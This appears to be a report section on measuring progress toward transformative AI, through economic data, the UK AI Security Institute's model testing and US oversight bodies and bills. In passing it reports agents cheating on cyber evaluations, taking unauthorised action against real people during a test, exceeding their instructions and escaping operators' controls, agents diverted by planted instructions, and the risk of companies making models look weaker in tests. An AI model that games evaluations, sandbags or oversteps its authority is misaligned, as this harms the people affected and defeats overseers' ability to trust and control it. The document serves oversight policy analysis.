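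Investors might also expect AI to help the American government pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If markets fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. On this account, good news about AI could lower rates if investors expected a moderate boom, and raise them only if investors began to expect a much larger one.

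Real rates have nevertheless risen in recent years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of America's natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To see how much of the rise came from AI news, they added up the changes in their four estimates over the three days around each AI release. In total, the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it.

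By May 2026, investors were pricing in a real interest rate of about 2% for the five years beginning in 2031, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may be adjusting to the huge sums that companies are spending on AI. This spending would raise rates even if it turned out to be a waste, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch's method could also miss a gradual change that has little to do with release dates.

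A one-point rise is about what the calculation above gives for a 10% chance of explosive growth, but its timing doesn't support that explanation. A rise of several points would be much harder to dismiss, unless fear of inflation or government default had caused it.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated AI's likely effect from the work it could take over. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that it would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade, so it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He multiplied three figures:

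productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. He used experiments with early AI tools to estimate a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is a little more than half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task was about 14%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives roughly 0.66%. He thought even this might be too high because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn, so he reduced the figure to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

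All three inputs are open to challenge. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the quality and price of AI have changed greatly since the experiments on cost savings. Even if each input were doubled, the total would be only about 5% over the decade, or half a percentage point a year. The formula adds up savings on existing tasks and excludes robots that build robots and AI that makes discoveries. Acemoglu's estimate is a useful guide to what better office software might do, and it doesn't conflict with Davidson's claim about machines that can replace all labour. In practice, Acemoglu and Davidson disagree about whether such machines are likely to come soon.

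### What to watch in the statistics

Government agencies already collect most of the data that could settle such arguments, but they designed these series for other purposes, and each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Main American source | What would be a strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Census Bureau | Firms hand over whole processes, and their output per worker rises |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics; payroll companies | Jobs disappear at every level of experience while output in those fields grows |
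| Total factor productivity | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Growth of 3% or more for several years |
| Information capital | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Its share of all capital rises faster each year |

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. A rising share shows that the technology is spreading, but a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. The results also depend on how the question is worded, as they did in the expert surveys. In late 2025 the bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about AI used in any business function. The measured share jumped, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

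Young workers may show the effects of AI first, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Official household surveys reach too few people to follow 22-year-olds in a single occupation, so Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after they allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. A gap confined to the young doesn't show that AI is transforming the economy. Employers might be hiring fewer trainees because they hired too many earlier, or because they expect more from AI than it can yet do. If employment of experienced workers also fell while their employers produced more, automation would be a much better explanation.

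Software provides a more direct check, because researchers can count both the code programmers write and the programs they release. If AI doubles the amount of code but people get no more useful software, the bottleneck has moved to testing, review or deciding what to build. Growth in released programs would be better evidence of a transformation than growth in code, and growth in programs that people use or pay for would be better still.

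Productivity figures come closest to the research agenda's definition, but they arrive late. One good year could reflect a recovery from recession, and statisticians revise their estimates. If American total factor productivity began growing by 4% a year in 2027, the first full-year figure would appear in 2028, and economists could hardly call the rise sustained before about 2030.

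## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

Productivity statistics may confirm a transformation only years after it begins. The British government wanted earlier evidence, so in 2023 it set up a team, now called the AI Security Institute, to test the most capable AI models, often before companies release them. The institute is part of the government but has no power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends largely on the companies' goodwill.

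### From scenarios to an institute

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for frontier AI in 2030. They differed in how capable and how safe AI becomes, who controls it, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one, developers release powerful but unpredictable open models. In another, companies automate so much work that the public turns against AI. A third has many moderately capable systems and widespread misuse, and a fourth has a system so general that nobody can evaluate it fully. In the last, AI disappoints. The office described the scenarios as planning aids, not predictions. To tell which scenario is becoming more likely, officials need regular measurements of what AI can do.

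By then the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that advanced AI could change the economy and labour markets "more quickly than any other technological advance in history". This is close to Karnofsky's comparison, but it concerns the speed of the change, not its size.

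The AI Security Institute grew quickly, and its *Fourth progress report* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in May 2024. Its budget is large for a body of this kind. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's funding, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That implies the British institute receives about $80 million a year, more than three times what Coefficient Giving is now paying Epoch.

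The institute's website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute defines its duties, so ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament to change the law.

### How the institute tests models

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of models that were already public. It examined their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous action, and tried to get past their safeguards. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

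The institute's researchers repeat the same kinds of task with each new model to track change. They run many of these tests on Inspect, free software the institute wrote, which presents the tasks, provides the tools and records the scores. They also read transcripts of what agents did, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model solved a problem or found a way around it. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a problem METR had run into a month earlier.

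Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use. Evaluators usually set a limit, partly to control costs. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of publications, describes experiments in which researchers raised the limit. The models could then do harder tasks, and the apparent speed of progress changed. A fixed limit keeps comparisons between models fair, but it can understate the abilities of a new model that makes better use of extra computing. It can also understate what a model could do for a well-funded attacker, who wouldn't keep to the limit.

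The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive, so outsiders have to take some of its most important findings on trust. Withholding details is reasonable for tests about biological weapons, since a detailed description of a test could help someone build a weapon.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute brought together two years of evaluations in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no second edition, so newer results are scattered among separate posts. These are some of the changes the report describes:

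| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | About 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

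CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that, in biology and chemistry, models had overtaken PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The second finding is much better evidence of real-world change, because a person who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out.

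The self-replication tests cover separate skills, such as obtaining computing power or copying a model's files. Passing 60% of them does not show that a model could perform every step in sequence and keep running outside a laboratory while people try to shut it down.

The last row of the table is the only one that measures protection. Computer Weekly reported that AI minister Kanishka Narayan presented such work as a way to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a system. But seven hours is still less than a working day for a skilled attacker, and two months after the report, the institute announced an automated technique for breaking through the best-defended systems. Officials may therefore learn little from improvement against human attackers about how long a safeguard will last once attackers also use automated techniques.

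### Measuring progress in cyberattacks

The institute's data series on models' cyberattack abilities is its most useful for judging the speed of progress. Its researchers use much the same method as METR to estimate the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

In late 2025 the institute estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. A few months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks become 2.8 times as long at the older rate and 5.9 times as long at the newer one. Over two years, they become eight times and about 34 times as long, so a defence agency that planned on the first estimate would have badly overestimated how much time it had. In May 2026 the institute reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

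It also builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network. An agent that is good at each step may still lose track of what it has learned or get stuck halfway, and a set of separate problems can miss these failures.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In a later round of tests, six of ten attempts succeeded. The increase is weak evidence of greater ability by itself. If the systems in both rounds were equally able and had nine successes between them, the second would have six or more about 18% of the time by chance. The change from no complete attacks to several is more significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one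 of the institute's simulations.

These networks had no active defenders. The results therefore show that a model can get through a vulnerable network by itself, but not that it could get through a well-protected company's network.

Ministers wrote to British companies within days of the institute finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told the companies that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise.

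The institute also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In the summer of 2026 it found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The narrower gap means that after the first warning about a dangerous ability, defenders have less time before almost anyone can use it.

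In 2026 the institute began to report more often on whether agents exceed their instructions. It found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra did so more often in simulated attacks than OpenAI's earlier models. By then, the institute's own precautions had already failed during a routine cyber evaluation, when agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The incident showed that testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. The institute published an account of it and tightened its security.

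### What companies allow it to see

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that the commitment was voluntary. It worked fairly well for some years. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had worked with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

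The weakness of the arrangement became obvious in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies might hold back new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

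In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) still consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting technical experts despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's way of working, which depends on early access to models, is under threat.

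Without early access, the institute could still test closed models after release and open ones at any time. This might delay its tracking of an ordinary product by only weeks. The loss would be much greater for models that companies use internally for months before releasing them, or never release. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that faster AI research would show up first in such models.

The government could legally require companies to give the institute access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier plan to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The government has not passed such a law. If it did, companies that now explain their systems informally might hand over only what the law requires, which is a reason to keep the voluntary cooperation alongside any legal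 power. The case for having the power as well is that a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation just before a worrying release, when the institute most needs access.

### Whether the new name narrowed the work

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics thought the institute was retreating from work on harms that AI was already causing and might lose interest in less conventional dangers.

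Ministers replied that the most serious risks remained in scope. In a statement to Parliament, the government promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report in *Letter AI Security Institute* and told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

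The institute's record since then supports him on that point. It has studied whether models would sabotage safety research, whether agents can escape their closed test environments, and whether AI will become harder to oversee. It has also published work on political information, persuasion and flattery, which goes well beyond security in the narrow sense.

The criticism is stronger on discrimination, because tests of cyberattacks won't reveal whether an AI system treats people unfairly. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, summarise a parliamentary committee's concern that biased data can lead AI to treat minorities and women unfairly, and that people may not know when an AI system has influenced a decision about them.

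The more important gap for tracking transformative AI is economic. The institute has made a useful start, but it has no long data series on jobs or output comparable to its measurements of cyberattacks. It has interviewed experts about what prevents AI from automating most cognitive labour, a threshold close to Karnofsky's jobs clause. It also worked with the government's Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of how AI affects productivity at common workplace tasks. In 2024 it paid Epoch to ask AI researchers how they expected their own work to be automated.

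### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), set out its concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham had become Prime Minister in July. The government published the four-page letter the next day, when Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

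*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Their main warning was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

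Burnham added that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributes those words to the letter, but Byrne's transcript shows them as Burnham's own comment between two quotations from it. The difference matters to anyone using the letter to judge how close the prospect is, because in the passages he quoted, the directors gave no date or probability and stressed their uncertainty twice.

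The letter is more definite about safeguards. According to the Reuters story, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute is well placed to judge this, because its staff have spent three years trying to defeat those techniques. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* relays another warning, that signs of self-improvement may appear only after the process has begun. If so, a government can't safely wait for clear signs before preparing.

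Burnham also said that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This figure measures effects, which the institute's tests can't do, but only roughly. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Some of the rise may also come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after months of news about it.

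### The G20 plan and the power to stop a release

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit in Manchester that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four principles for it:

- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and step in.
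- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His office said the Budget had provided another £500 million. That sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI, so it does not show how much funding the institute receives.

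None of this would yet let anyone in Britain block a dangerous model. Twelve days before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had called the institute's work invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. These included having no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted controls on training and internal use, which matter if a system can cause harm before its developer sells it.

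The House of Commons committee proposes a new law and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make the institute itself a licensing authority. The committee's separation of roles seems better for tracking AI, because researchers who also granted licences would have to defend their past decisions whenever they published a new result.

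A British regulator would have limited reach, since companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. It could keep a service out of Britain, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in California from training the next model, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. These limits are the best argument for seeking an international agreement.

It is a weaker argument for delaying a British law until others agree. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. By December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home. Burnham himself told MPs that the Manchester summit would be too late to respond. If the cyber tasks that models can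 handle kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, they would be almost six times as long by the summit, when the institute would still need the companies' permission to test a model before release.

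## The United States: from a 2016 recommendation to the Super Intelligence Force

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the American government was advised in 2016 to monitor AI, seven years before Britain set up its institute. The government has since created a commission, a testing centre, a military committee and a White House task force, but none of them has published regular measurements like the British institute's.

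### The 2016 list of milestones

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is a White House body that coordinates research policy across federal agencies. In October 2016, five months after Karnofsky published his definition of transformative AI, the NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that one of its subcommittees "monitor developments in AI, and report regularly to senior Administration leadership". The subcommittee was to keep a list of milestones and revise it as expert opinion changed. The council also recommended that the government monitor progress in other countries and that companies tell officials when they expected to reach a milestone soon.

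The council had asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. Some suggested success at broader, less structured jobs, such as a robot doing all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that replaced several specialised ones, or solving a specific problem such as transfer learning, which means using what was learned from one task to pick up another quickly. Language models have arguably passed the last two milestones, since models of broadly the same design now translate, write software and interpret images. Household robots appear to have lagged behind. A subcommittee tracking these milestones would therefore have had something to report by the early 2020s, but the council had not decided what officials should do when one was reached.

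The council cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been better than a coin toss, and it suggested surveying experts repeatedly to see how their opinions changed. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made AI companies more secretive. That has happened, so Epoch now has to estimate how much computing power companies use.

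The administration changed three months after the report came out. In 2018, the White House formed a select committee on AI within the same council to coordinate federal research, according to ExecutiveGov. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, welcomed the decision to continue the council's AI work and give it a higher rank. But coordinating research is different from watching for general AI, and the list of milestones seems never to have become a regular public report.

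### The National Security Commission on AI

Also in 2018, Defence Secretary James Mattis asked for a presidential commission that would help the country lead in what he called a "transformation of the human condition". Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that summer, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. It considered even electricity an inadequate comparison for AI's effect on national security, but it did not define a threshold that anyone could watch for. It concentrated on competition with China, and most of its advice concerned research money, skilled workers, chips and the military's use of AI. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's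 measurement agency, to provide regularly updated standards and tests for AI systems. The commission closed in October 2021, two years before NIST had a unit for testing the most advanced models.

### One centre with three names

That unit began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. The US institute used this access for its joint tests with the British institute later that year.

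In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its duties now included assessing foreign AI systems and promoting American leadership in standards. In February 2026, for example, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gave the centre a part in developing standards for AI agents, with the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

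The centre's best-known evaluation under that name, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found DeepSeek's models less capable, especially at software and cyber tasks, and much easier to misuse. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. The council had recommended this kind of comparison between countries in 2016. But the centre has a duty to promote American AI, which gives it a reason to prefer results that favour American models, so outsiders need enough detail to repeat the tests.

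The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a September 2026 order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By then it was in difficulty. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. The head of NIST now runs it in addition to NIST.

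The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it. Such guides can improve other people's tests, but they do not show what the latest models can do, which is what someone tracking AI would most want from an agency with early access.

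A separate NIST programme could also help. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will grade models on data that only the agency holds. Developers can't train on test questions they have never seen, so this avoids one of the problems that damaged confidence in FrontierMath. Tests of agents need more than secret questions, however. Sayash Kapoor, one of the two proponents of treating AI as normal technology, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. He pointed out that a test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

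### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress has given the task of looking ahead to general AI to the Defense Department. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. The committee has to do four main things:

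- It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
- It must analyse, over several time horizons, how AI models and the technologies behind them could lead to AGI. The list of technologies runs from agents to new chip designs and the infrastructure needed to run AI at scale.
- It must assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, and propose defences.
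- It must examine how AI would affect military commanders, and how people could override it.

The second duty is unusually close to tracking transformative AI, and it covers inputs as well as capabilities. A Senate bill in July 2025 had called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*, 2025). But the act does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee can choose its own definition. The expert surveys show that a change of wording can move a forecast by decades.

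The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The act required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

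Whether the committee has ever met is unclear. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it had met or even existed, and no report of a meeting seems to have appeared since. The department doesn't have to announce the committee's meetings, so this is weak evidence that nothing has happened. But *The NDAA* also notes that the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members have other demanding jobs and may leave the work to subordinates with less authority.

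Pressure from Congress could help. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. According to Axios (2026), he wrote in his letter that many experts expect AI to match or surpass people soon at various tasks, including AI research. But even a good report in January would be only a single forecast. To learn how quickly such AI was approaching, the committee would have to repeat its analysis during 2027, which the act allows but doesn't require.

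A different part of the act requires the department to assess the AI systems it already uses by January 2028. The assessments can leave out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research or testing, although these could include some of the most powerful systems. In June 2026 the president gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The military could therefore be using several more generations of models before the department completes the assessments.

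### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces his announcement, which describes super intelligence as something "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Karnofsky used almost the same comparison to describe an event to watch for, while Trump used it as a reason for America to stay ahead.

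The new vocabulary also makes American documents harder to interpret. Officially, "super intelligence" now means AI in general, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so an agency could use it for an ordinary chatbot. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the September order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, a deadline that passed on 28 November.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff.

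At its first meeting, in October, the Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force also plans a way for AI companies to give the government early warnings and regular notice of hacks, breaches and safeguard failures. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites reports that the Force must itself deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the period began with the announcement, that report is due around 1 February 2027, within days of the Pentagon committee's.

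Incident reports could become the government's most direct evidence of what AI systems do outside tests. The 2016 report noted that commercial aviation had a system for sharing incident data, while the car industry had nothing comparable. NIST is now working out what an AI incident report should contain. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to cover malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks, because AI systems can do harm without being hacked. But under a voluntary scheme, an increase in reports could mean that there were more accidents or only that companies were reporting more of them. Officials could more easily tell which if every company had to report the same kinds of event, along with how much it uses its agents.

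### Outside auditors by 31 December

The Force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to check that monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee the whole process and make sure problems get fixed.

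The accord gave no dates for these steps. On 3 December the Force met the companies, which agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The companies face no legal penalty for missing these dates.

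An audit could show outsiders the unreleased models that companies use internally, which is where METR found the clearest signs of faster AI research at Anthropic. That will depend on the auditor's access and on what the company lets it publish. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also sets no common method, so a good result may not mean the same thing at different companies. The auditors are also to examine safety controls, but a company can have excellent controls while its models improve at an alarming speed.

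Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to check their findings and enforce the law. In an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply rely on companies to report that they had done the work. The government needs its own technical staff to check the findings, and most of the civilian government's frontier model testers work at the centre in Commerce.

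### Closer to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

People who favour a closer relationship think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also help the Force judge whether any early warnings from companies are serious, which a lawyer or personnel official can't do without expert help. A finding about a dangerous model is also more useful if it reaches somebody who can act on it within days.

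Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry or suit the president's policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. In his view, this draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Even without censorship, accurate results could give a misleading overall picture if the White House favoured tests of Chinese models over tests of American ones.

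The centre has stopped publishing model reports, but the new arrangement may not be the cause, because Congress was already asking about it in August, before the Force existed. The centre was also never very independent, since it belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. But its staff may now answer to people whose role nobody has publicly defined, which makes it harder to find out who decided to withhold a result.

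The British institute's published letter to the Prime Minister shows that a testing body can advise a head of government and still speak publicly. But the letter supported a policy he was already promoting, so it was not a hard test of the institute's independence. A better safeguard would be a legal duty to publish results on a fixed schedule, omitting only details that would help an attacker. The centre could then advise the White House closely without letting it control what everyone else learns.

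### Three bills to make testing compulsory

No American arrangement so far forces a company to submit a model for testing. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the Coefficient-funded news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

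| Proposal | Who would test | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models meet government safety standards before the company uses or releases them | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer gets approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
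| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who is still seeking Republican support |

SAFE AI would reveal the most about progress towards transformative AI, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The other two rely on private organisations, which can probably expand faster than the government and pay specialists more. But if developers choose and pay those organisations, an evaluator may hesitate to fail a customer. Government evaluators avoid that problem only if Congress pays for enough of them. The centre's whole budget comes to less than $1.7 million for each of the six companies that signed the accord.

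SAFE AI would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

A limit on resources would be fairly easy to check, although better algorithms would gradually weaken it. A limit on the growth of capabilities would need a measure of progress that could hold up in court. Even with Anthropic's own data, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company's models were improving. A company near its limit would also have a reason to make a model look weaker in tests than it is. Human oversight may be easier to verify, for instance by checking who approves each major experiment, but staff can approve an AI system's suggestions without examining them closely.

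Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main problem with SAFE AI. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time. The emergency power would help in the meantime only if officials knew when to use it, and until the compulsory tests began, they would depend mostly on what companies chose to show them.

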